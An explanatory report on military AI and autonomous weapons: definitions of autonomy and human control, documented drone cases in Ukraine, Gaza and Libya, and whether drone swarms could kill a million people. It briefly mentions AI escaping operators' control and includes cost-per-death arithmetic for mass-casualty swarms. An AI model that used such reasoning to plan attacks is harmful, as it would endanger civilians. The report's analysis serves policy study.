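# Autonomous Warfare and Military AI as a Direct Cause of Catastrophe

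## What do autonomous warfare, catastrophe and a direct route mean?

Autonomous warfare is fighting in which machines take over tasks that soldiers once did, such as finding, choosing and attacking targets. The term usually also covers software that advises commanders by sorting intelligence, ranking targets or warning of an incoming attack. Some of this technology is much older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces it back to the Second World War, when navies used torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. AI lets machines recognise a wider range of things, and armed forces now leave more decisions to it.

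Some researchers fear that this shift could itself cause a catastrophe. Others worry more about its side effects, such as a race between great powers in which nobody takes the time to make AI safe. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "autonomous", "catastrophe" and "cause" each have a loose sense and a strict one. Officials tend to use the loose senses. For example, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a new American command for military drone operations in general, even though a person steers many military drones from take-off to impact.

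### Weapons that choose and software that advises

In the strict sense, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the predominant view in nearly the same words. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, while a human formally decides. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the capacity to select a target without human intervention separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems.

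Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by their place in a "loop" of decisions. A human in the loop must approve each attack, a human on the loop can stop an attack but does not have to approve it, and a human out of the loop has no part in the decision.

A targeting program might search intercepted calls, drone video and old reports, then rank buildings by how likely enemy fighters are to be using them. An officer reads the top entry and approves or rejects a strike. The software is a decision-support system, and the officer is in the loop. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says that Israel has reportedly used AI in this way in Gaza, and that the definition of autonomous weapons then under negotiation at the United Nations would not cover such tools. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn human approval into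 a formality.

A ship's automatic anti-missile gun puts the human on the loop. The system detects a fast incoming object by radar, classifies it as a threat, aims and fires without waiting for a person to approve each burst, because the missile might arrive first. A sailor watches and can switch the gun off. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a standard definition of such weapons as ones that work "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Dozens of countries have had these guns on their ships for years. They are officially autonomous weapons, because the American definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes systems that an operator supervises.

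The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is an explosive drone that picks its own radar targets. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares any radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. Nobody approves the particular radar it hits, so the human is out of the loop from launch onwards.

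### Why autonomy is a matter of degree

The categories are less clear than these cases suggest. Calling a whole weapon "autonomous" hides the fact that it performs many functions, each of which a person or a machine may handle. A drone may fly itself, hold its place in a formation, recognise a tank, choose between two tanks and release a bomb. A drone that steers itself home raises few of the concerns raised by one that chooses whom to kill. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its own flight path after losing the radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) uses the operation to show how unclear the line between categories can be.

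Target selection consists of smaller tasks. Even with the Harpy, as Sari points out, people decided beforehand that active enemy radars are legitimate targets, assembled the signal library, and set how close a match must be. The machine gathers the signals, assesses the match and selects a particular radar. Nobody can take that last step in advance. A commander may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

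An older American design is close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a missile built to release small anti-tank munitions over a group of vehicles that people had chosen. Each munition would then find its own target within the group. American policy classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it attacks a specific group that an operator has selected. But suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones, which coordinate with one another on a shared task, against a column of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the column has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Just Security finds no clear answer in the American rules on whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the column. If they did, the machines would be doing much more of the choosing, even though the weapon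 and the order had not changed since launch.

People also disagree about whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by how its owners use it. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator has made the final decision to attack. Just Security therefore treats it as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva instead agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons based on capability. It covers any system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the description phrase by phrase. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair stressed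 that the test is capability, and that a system which picks its own targets within a class set by humans still falls under the description. The Altius would therefore probably qualify, regardless of how its operators use it.

A weapon's capability deserves a good deal of weight in judging the risk of catastrophe. If only a procedure keeps a weapon from acting on its own, a commander facing jammed radios or a losing battle can drop that procedure within hours. Current use still matters because it shows which decisions people have given up.

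Small differences in wording also change which weapons count as autonomous. The Geneva text joins its three verbs with "and", while a Senate bill in the U.S. Congress has "identify, select, or engage", which on a literal reading would cover a weapon that only identifies targets. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), an earlier version of the American rules, excluded cyber systems. Under the strict sense given above, however, a program that chooses for itself which networks to damage is an autonomous weapon. None of these definitions has treaty force. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that American and Russian opposition kept a November conference from ordering treaty negotiations.

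### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

Researchers who study the worst disasters distinguish global catastrophes from existential ones, but they disagree about where a global catastrophe begins. In an early and influential proposal, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that an event with 10,000 deaths, such as a major earthquake, might not qualify. An event with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. Much of the harm that military AI might plausibly do falls between these two markers.

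Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of directly connected events, that kills at least one million people across at least several regions of the world within minutes to several years. They concede that any such threshold is contestable. The atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki together killed at least 214,000 people, about a fifth of that threshold.

An existential catastrophe is far worse. It means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropic donors, uses the phrase "the unrecoverable loss of our potential". A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

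Suppose automated forces set off a four-month war between two large powers. It kills 600,000 people, nearly all of them in East Asia, and costs the world economy 12 trillion dollars in sunk ships, ruined factories and lost trade. Under the definition used by Maas and colleagues, this is not a global catastrophe because too few people die in too few regions, but under Bostrom and Ćirković's definition the economic loss alone makes it one. If the same war spread to bases and cities on three continents and killed two million people, it would pass the one-million-death threshold but still be far from an existential catastrophe. Two people who disagree about whether autonomous warfare "could be catastrophic" may therefore be picturing the same war but defining catastrophe differently.

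The one-million threshold is the most useful here because it is low enough to include a large conventional war and high enough to exclude ordinary battlefield disasters. But if a government used autonomous weapons to murder two million of its own citizens, the killings would not meet the "several regions" condition, though it would be strange not to call them a catastrophe. The condition measures a disaster's geographical reach, which is a poor guide to its gravity.

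### Direct and indirect routes

On a direct route to catastrophe, a military AI system's own attacks, errors or advice cause the catastrophe or set off the war that does. On an indirect route, military AI changes the background conditions, and a later, separate cause brings about the catastrophe. Founders Pledge calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", and the dangers it lists under that heading include both kinds. The route is direct if automated systems speed up a crisis until a commander acts on a machine's mistake, but indirect if military competition leads governments to rush the development of AI and a civilian system escapes control ten years later.

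Military AI could directly cause a catastrophe in two ways, and the likelihood of each depends on different things. First, autonomous weapons could do the killing themselves. The death toll would then depend on how many weapons an attacker can build and deliver, and on how many people each can kill, which is why Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms will cause a million deaths in the near future. Second, military AI could set off a war that people then fight with other weapons, especially nuclear ones. The number of autonomous weapons hardly matters in this case, because the means of killing millions already exist and one error at a bad moment might be enough to bring them into use.

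Maas and colleagues distinguish between military AI as a global catastrophic risk in its own right and as a contributor to other risks, and they discuss nuclear war mainly in the second category. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's mistake would still be a direct catastrophe as this report uses the term, because the mistake set it off.

The hardest case to classify as direct or indirect is a leader who orders a strike in response to a false warning. Suppose that an AI system monitoring satellite and radar data for missile launches mistakes a harmless pattern for an incoming attack. Officers pass the warning to the president, who has a few minutes to decide and orders retaliation. The AI's part could be called indirect, because no autonomous weapon is involved and a human makes the decision.

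But the route is direct if, with everything else unchanged, the president would not have given the order without the false warning. In that case the system's error set off the war, though this causal claim does not excuse the president or the officials who bought the system and trusted it. If the president had already decided to attack and used the warning as a pretext, the AI did not cause the war, because the attack would have happened anyway. The route is indirect if the false alarm came from an old radar with no AI in it, and the president believed it because years of rivalry over military AI had put both sides on edge. Real crises would often be less clear. When human spies and ordinary radar also point towards an attack, the AI's warning is one cause among several, and "direct" becomes a matter of degree, as "autonomous" is.

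### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Strategists distinguish two ways a war can grow without anybody wanting it to. One is accidental escalation, in which an unintended event makes the conflict grow. For example, an armed patrol drone might mistake a coastguard vessel for a warship and sink it, and the other side might shoot back. A false missile warning can also cause accidental escalation.

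In inadvertent escalation, a deliberate act provokes a reaction that the attacker did not expect. For example, a commander sends drones to destroy a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. The strike goes to plan, but the commander does not know that the enemy also relies on that radar to detect nuclear attacks. The enemy's leaders take its loss as the start of a nuclear strike.

The two kinds of escalation need different remedies. Better testing might prevent the sinking of the coastguard vessel, but it would not help in the radar case, where every machine worked as its makers promised. Either kind could lead to a flash war, in which automated systems respond to one another's attacks and the fighting grows faster than people can stop it.

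The direct routes to examine are therefore mass killing by autonomous weapons, a conventional war that automated forces start or widen, nuclear use, and cyberattack. Nuclear use could follow from a false warning, bad advice, or the fear that AI will let an enemy destroy a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). The main indirect route is an arms race that weakens AI safety and ends in loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims their operators can no longer predict, restrain or override.

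## How many combat decisions do machines already make?

All these routes become more plausible as machines take over more combat decisions. In late 2026, machines make many of the small decisions in an attack, such as how to steer and when to dive, but far fewer decisions about what to attack. Machine vision guides thousands of cheap drones onto targets that people have picked. A few types of drone, nearly all of them used in the war in Ukraine, appear to pick their own targets. Away from the front line, software produces lists of targets, sometimes faster than officers can properly check them.

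### Steering and the final dive

Automation has gone furthest in steering, which the pilot of an ordinary attack drone does by radio while watching its video. Some drones now navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the terrain, so they need neither a pilot nor satellite signals. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. A unit that used ten drones to destroy each truck would then need about three.

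Many drones can also finish an attack on their own. Russia introduced machine vision with its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), and now puts it on much cheaper aircraft. The most common is the Molniya, a plywood drone that originally cost about 300 dollars. Its operator locks on to a target on the screen, and the onboard computer then steers the drone toward it until impact, even if the radio link fails. All mass-produced versions have this function, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

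The Molniya's standard software follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without identifying what it is. If the operator mistook an ambulance for an army truck, the software would not detect the error. But a person chooses the target, so the standard Molniya is not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

Ukraine's newest interceptor drones show why the amount of automation is a poor measure of human control. They hunt the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that one new system automates 95% of an interception, according to Ukrainian News' *Interceptor drones that autonomously shoot down Shahed scaled up in Ukraine*. The operator still makes the most important decision, selecting the target and giving the order to attack.

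### Drones that pick their own targets

The Russian V2U drone comes much closer to the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian specialists have examined several. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems that let an operator reach them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but they had a small Nvidia computer, which reportedly runs an image-recognition network to search for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

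In one reported case from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group selected the target itself. But an operator may have redirected them, because V2Us from the following two months still had modems.

V2Us also appear to coordinate with one another. Six or seven fly in a staggered formation, and if air defences destroy one, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS suggests that each drone's camera recognises markings on its neighbours' wings, which would let the group coordinate without radio, but acknowledges that it inferred this from images. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted more elaborate swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no public evidence that anyone has used them in battle, and the Ukrainian soldiers it interviewed could not confirm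 any use.

### The strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia

The most detailed evidence about a drone that picks its own targets comes from a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack and reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. The Russian exile outlets Meduza (*A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer*) and The Insider summarise the findings.

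Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of several Molniya drones that had struck the city. They found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained Nvidia Jetson Orins, which are robotics computer modules that cost a few hundred dollars. The data was not encrypted, so the experts could view stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also read code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

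The code is the most important part of this evidence. A missing antenna rules out radio control, but a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable or flies to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either. A program that lists things to attack is hard to explain unless its makers meant the drone to select among them. However, the reading of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what the software did. Meduza notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

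According to the Ukrainian account, the operators chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. Near the station, the drone selected the exact object to hit, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It never reached the tanks; according to The Insider, it failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

The three people therefore died because the drone failed to avoid a building while attacking a civilian site that Russian operators had selected, not because it picked them out to kill. An older drone on the same mission might also have killed them. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that Russian drones are "deciding which humans to kill", which overstates what happened in this strike. Autonomy still mattered, because there was no pilot to steer round the building or break off the attack.

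Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia was using the autonomous Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia, as Levytska reported in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). The numbers may still be modest, because according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026), Russia launches up to ten Molniyas of all kinds a day in that area. Even if all of them were autonomous, that would be at most about 300 a month.

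Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her claim does not rule out earlier killings of soldiers by such drones, or earlier killings by other armies' autonomous drones.

### Earlier and less certain cases

Ukraine may have killed soldiers with fully autonomous drones two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described a test to New Scientist in which ten quadcopters flew to the front in "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found in a set area (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy's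 company has not repeated the test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

If the account is true, machines made more of the decisions here than in Zaporizhzhia, because people picked only the area. But the account comes from one man, who makes drones for a living. The quadcopters sent back no video, so he must have learned of any deaths some other way.

Ukraine officially bans the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, but Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from these tests.

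The Hornet, a 6,000-dollar American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks, is harder to classify. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says it can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it without a connection to the pilot. But it has a radio link, so a pilot may often be watching and choosing. In videos of its attacks, a red square appears around a truck before the drone dives. The square could mark a target the drone selected itself or one it suggested and a pilot accepted. Barros says the precise role of AI is unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment on the piloting system, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

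The oldest of these claims concerns Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, in which forces backing the Tripoli government had probably used a small Turkish attack drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating troops. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. This describes the weapons' programming but does not establish that any of them selected and hit a person. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually (KPBS, 2021). The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but it attributed them to remotely piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons together, according to a case study from the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed out that the panel never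 specified whether the autonomous weapons had killed anyone. Libya is therefore weaker evidence than Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had wreckage and code to examine.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Jamming explains much of the interest in autonomous drones. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, blocking the pilot's commands and the drone's video. This costs far less than shooting drones down. Each jammer covers only certain frequencies and a certain area, and cannot run around the clock, but a drone that needs no link is immune to jamming altogether. It also emits no control signal for a detector to pick up, so the people below may get no warning. Ukraine has to shoot down the autonomous Molniya drone rather than jam it, and confirmed its first success in July 2026.

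Some drones avoid jamming and keep a human pilot by trailing a thin glass fibre that carries the signals. However, CSIS explains that the cable adds weight, which leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. An onboard computer avoids most of these drawbacks. Keeping a person in control therefore makes the weapon less effective, and an army that is losing vehicles and soldiers every day has a strong reason to give up that control.

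Each side's jamming gives the other a reason to automate targeting. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) summarises an interview in which Beskrestnov predicted that jamming would eventually make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, as it already has in Ukraine. Ukraine's long-range drones would then need another way to find their targets. He also expects Russia's Shaheds to start identifying targets with AI.

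Jammers cannot cut off a drone that flies without a link to its operator, but the operator cannot recall it either, even if a school bus pulls into the targeted petrol station or the two governments agree a ceasefire. Today's small drones are in the air only briefly, since a 100-kilometre flight at 100 kilometres an hour takes one hour. The problem would be much greater with a weapon that could wait over an area for days.

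### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems probably influence far more attacks than autonomous drones do, because armed forces already use them widely. The American Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses image recognition to find and classify possible targets in surveillance data. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports that Israel has used the Lavender and Gospel systems, which draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

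An officer's approval is less of a safeguard when the officer can check less. Gault, citing the magazine +972, writes that Israel's military did not thoroughly vet the lists of people that the Lavender software marked for killing in Gaza. If so, approval was a formality, and the software was in effect choosing many of the targets. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the ICRC, told Gault that people trust such systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as soldiers at war normally are.

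The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 raised the same worry on a larger scale. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said American forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, and gave the figure as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets (AFP, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, 2026).

The figure of 1,000 targets is one analyst's upper figure, and it does not show that approval was a formality. If one officer took an hour to check each target, 100 officers could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day, and a large military could supply that many. With only ten officers, each target would get six minutes. The number of officers matters as much as the number of targets, and so does their access to evidence other than the software's output.

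### What people still decide

People still decide whether to fight, where to send weapons and which kinds of objects count as targets. In most drone attacks they also choose the particular target. AFP reported in November 2026 that autonomous weapons of the kind under discussion at the United Nations were not yet in widespread use. Human control is weakest at the end of a weapon's flight without a radio link, when no person takes part, and in the review of long target lists, which people may approve without adding any judgment of their own.

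This balance could change quickly. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). The Pentagon is also preparing to use uncrewed weapons on a much larger scale. Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Under a memo of 30 November 2026, it would begin operating on 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but officials noted in the memo that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

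The command's approved mission is to work with industry to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and at scale. The mission does not commit the United States to letting the weapons select targets, and American policy still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal, points out that a software update or a new sensor can greatly expand what a drone does within a week of its purchase, while military rules are written as if a weapon stays much the same throughout its service life. An army that owns 100,000 remotely piloted drones with suitable onboard computers could turn them into autonomous weapons without building any new aircraft.

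## Could autonomous weapons alone kill a million people?

If an army made 100,000 drones autonomous through a software update, it would no longer need pilots to fly them. Some researchers conclude that large numbers of such drones should be classed as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. That classification is easier to defend for tens of thousands of deaths than for a million. Factories can probably now make enough drones to kill a million people, at a price many governments could afford. Getting the drones past any defences to that many people is much harder, and most of the states best able to do it already have nuclear weapons. A government that uses such weapons against people under its own control is the worrying exception.

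### Why some researchers call swarms weapons of mass destruction

With most conventional weapons, the number of people an army can kill depends on how many people it can send to do the killing. An ordinary attack drone occupies a pilot for its whole flight. If 1,000 pilots each flew ten drones a day, they would need 1,000 days to launch ten million. Drones that find their own targets remove this limit because they don't each need a pilot.

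The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and two co-authors made this argument in an essay that the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length. They wrote that "essentially unlimited numbers can be launched by a small number of people", and called this an inescapable consequence of autonomy. They overstate this, because autonomy replaces the pilots but people still have to build the drones, maintain them and move them to where the victims are. Until someone automates those jobs too, ten million drones require a very large organisation.

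In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, the security consultant Zachary Kallenborn (2020) gives two reasons for classing armed, fully autonomous swarms as such weapons. One is scale, since a swarm's owner can always add enough drones to pass any threshold for mass casualties. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he notes that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

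His other reason is that swarms cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Software might distinguish a rifle from a rake but fail to identify the person holding the rifle as a farmer, or as a wounded soldier whom the laws of war protect. Drones in a swarm also share information, so one drone's mistake can spread. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the Mexican lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez imagines a drone that mistakes a school bus for a target and leads the rest of the swarm to attack other school buses.

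Other critics fear that the drones will be too selective. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which kills whoever is in range, a drone could pick out people by their perceived ethnicity, gender or religious dress, according to the campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*. Both fears can be justified, because software that confuses farmers with fighters may still recognise a human being or a crude visible sign of group membership. That would be enough for an attacker who does not mind errors. Selectivity could also make mass killing more tempting, since the attacker could spare the buildings and perhaps its own supporters.

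A weapon of mass destruction cannot necessarily kill a million people. Kallenborn considers drone swarms less lethal than the traditional weapons in the category. His *In Defense of 'WMD'* places them alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones. By his figures, chemical weapons caused more than 1.3 million casualties in the First World War but only about 90,000 deaths, even though several great powers used them for years. His rough baseline for a swarm capable of mass destruction is 1,000 armed drones. If each killed one person, the toll would be a thousandth of the million-death threshold.

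The label still has practical effects. Two treaties ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from orbit without defining the term, so they would cover swarms if governments accepted that swarms qualify. The label could also change how the public reacts to an attack. Kallenborn cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% favoured it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons.

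### What would a million deaths cost?

Aguirre has estimated the cost of killing 100,000 people with small autonomous drones, and Maas and colleagues set out his assumptions. Each drone costs 100 dollars, half of the drones succeed in killing someone, and delivery doubles the cost. The attacker therefore pays 200 dollars for each drone it sends and needs two drones for each death, which makes 400 dollars a death and 40 million dollars for 100,000 deaths. In general:

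cost per death = (price of a drone × 2) ÷ share of drones that kill someone

Forty million dollars is little for a weapon on this scale, and falls within the 18 to 53 million dollars that Maas and colleagues quote for a single North Korean nuclear warhead. But Aguirre's inputs are optimistic for the attacker. In *The Future of Drone Warfare*, Schneier quotes a Ukrainian drone instructor who puts the cost of a small, human-piloted attack drone at up to 400 dollars. The computer modules in Russia's autonomous Molniya drones cost another few hundred dollars. Mass production might bring these prices down, but very cheap drones tend to be very small, and Maas and colleagues doubt that the tiniest could do much more than reconnaissance.

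Suppose instead that a drone costs 500 dollars and one in ten kills someone. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the success rate of such an attack. Each death would cost 10,000 dollars, 25 times Aguirre's figure, and a million deaths would require ten million drones and 10 billion dollars. The table adds a case in which only one drone in a hundred kills someone.

| Assumptions | Cost per death | Drones needed for a million deaths | Total cost |
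|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's: 100 dollars a drone, half succeed | 400 dollars | 2 million | 400 million dollars |
| Illustration: 500 dollars a drone, one in ten succeeds | 10,000 dollars | 10 million | 10 billion dollars |
| Illustration: 500 dollars a drone, one in a hundred succeeds | 100,000 dollars | 100 million | 100 billion dollars |

Almost no terrorist group could raise $10 billion, but many states spend more than that on their armed forces each year. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin takes $100 billion as a safe upper limit on what a superpower would pay for such a weapon. At that limit, cost alone would stop a superpower only if about 99 of every 100 drones failed.

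The formula also assumes that killing the last person is no harder than killing the first, which is unlikely. Survivors would be harder to reach once they heard of the attack and stayed indoors. However, some drones would kill several people. Maas and colleagues consider equipping each drone to kill dozens, but point out that the attacker would then run short of munitions instead of drones.

### Could anyone build and deliver enough drones?

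Maas and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They argued that factories made too few of them, that delivery was an unsolved problem, and that states already had better-established ways to kill on this scale. The first objection is weaker now because production has increased.

To show how small the market was, they cited a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the next decade. They also noted that the civilian industry was much larger, selling about five million consumer drones in 2020. If it all switched to making weapons, they wrote, attacks on a catastrophic scale could become feasible.

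The war in Ukraine has since produced a military industry of about that size. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year. That is about 18 times the number of attack and surveillance drones that Janes expected the whole world to buy in ten years, though the comparison is rough because the forecast presumably concerned larger and more expensive aircraft. Ukraine's defence ministry said in early 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. China could probably outproduce both countries. Its companies dominate the consumer drone market, and even the Ukrainian drone that Schneier describes contained Chinese microchips and parts from AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site.

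Building ten million drones would take a little under seven years at Russia's rate and a little over two at the rate Ukraine planned. Russia and Ukraine use up their drones at the front, but a government at peace could stockpile them. Most of these drones have human pilots, but each new one with a suitable computer might be made autonomous. Production limits are therefore no longer a good reason to rule out a million deaths.

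Drones in the same war have killed few people relative to their number. If half of the 1.5 million Russian drones had each killed someone, the rate in Aguirre's estimate, a single year's production would have killed 750,000 people. The actual toll is far lower because many drones carry no explosives, many attack vehicles, and soldiers know how to hide. Civilians caught in the open would be easier to kill, so the success rate against them remains uncertain, but one in two is probably far too high against people who expect an attack.

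Delivery remains a serious obstacle. Turchin notes that small drones fly for around ten minutes and cover a kilometre or two, so a larger carrier has to bring them close, which he expects to cost more than the drones. Doubling the price, as Aguirre does, may therefore not be enough. Long-range drones such as the Shahed do not need a carrier, but they cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At $20,000 each, ten million would cost $200 billion. The threshold also requires deaths in several regions of the world, so an attacker would have to deliver drones on more than one continent.

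The argument from rival weapons is sound for nuclear powers. A state that wants to deter its enemies by threatening mass death needs a reliable weapon, and Kallenborn thinks swarms would make poor deterrents because so many defences against them exist. He has also written that swarms could be as destructive as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, which killed far fewer than a million people. Maas and colleagues infer that armed forces would use swarms to supplement nuclear weapons, not replace them.

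The essay *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* argues that states without nuclear weapons have the most to gain from mass-casualty drones, because they could build them without the fissile material that other governments watch for, and could plausibly say that the drones were for ordinary military use. The essay seems right about which states would be tempted, but few of them could deliver millions of drones to a distant country, so they mostly endanger their neighbours and their own citizens.

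### How well would defences work?

The best-known dispute about defences began in November 2017, when Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, released the short drama *Slaughterbots*. In it, tiny drones recognise people by their faces and kill them, and a salesman boasts that 25 million dollars' worth could wipe out half a city. By Kallenborn's count, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

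Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, replied in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument, according to the extract in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that the technology existed, but in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) he disputed four assumptions about people and institutions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He wrote that even chicken wire would stop the drones in the film, and that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and snare small drones.

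Russell, Aguirre and their co-authors replied in the same magazine a few weeks later. They doubted that anyone could quickly develop cheap defences covering a wide area, and cited the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had a strong incentive to find countermeasures, but its countermeasures were still at most 1.5% effective after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties.

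The Blitz killed roughly 43,000 British civilians, or about one person per sortie, although the bombers met almost no effective resistance and each carried far more explosive than a small drone. Many people survived because they took shelter and because most bombs missed. Drones that seek out people would miss less often, but the Blitz still shows that an attacker can get through nearly every time and kill far fewer people than the number of weapons suggests.

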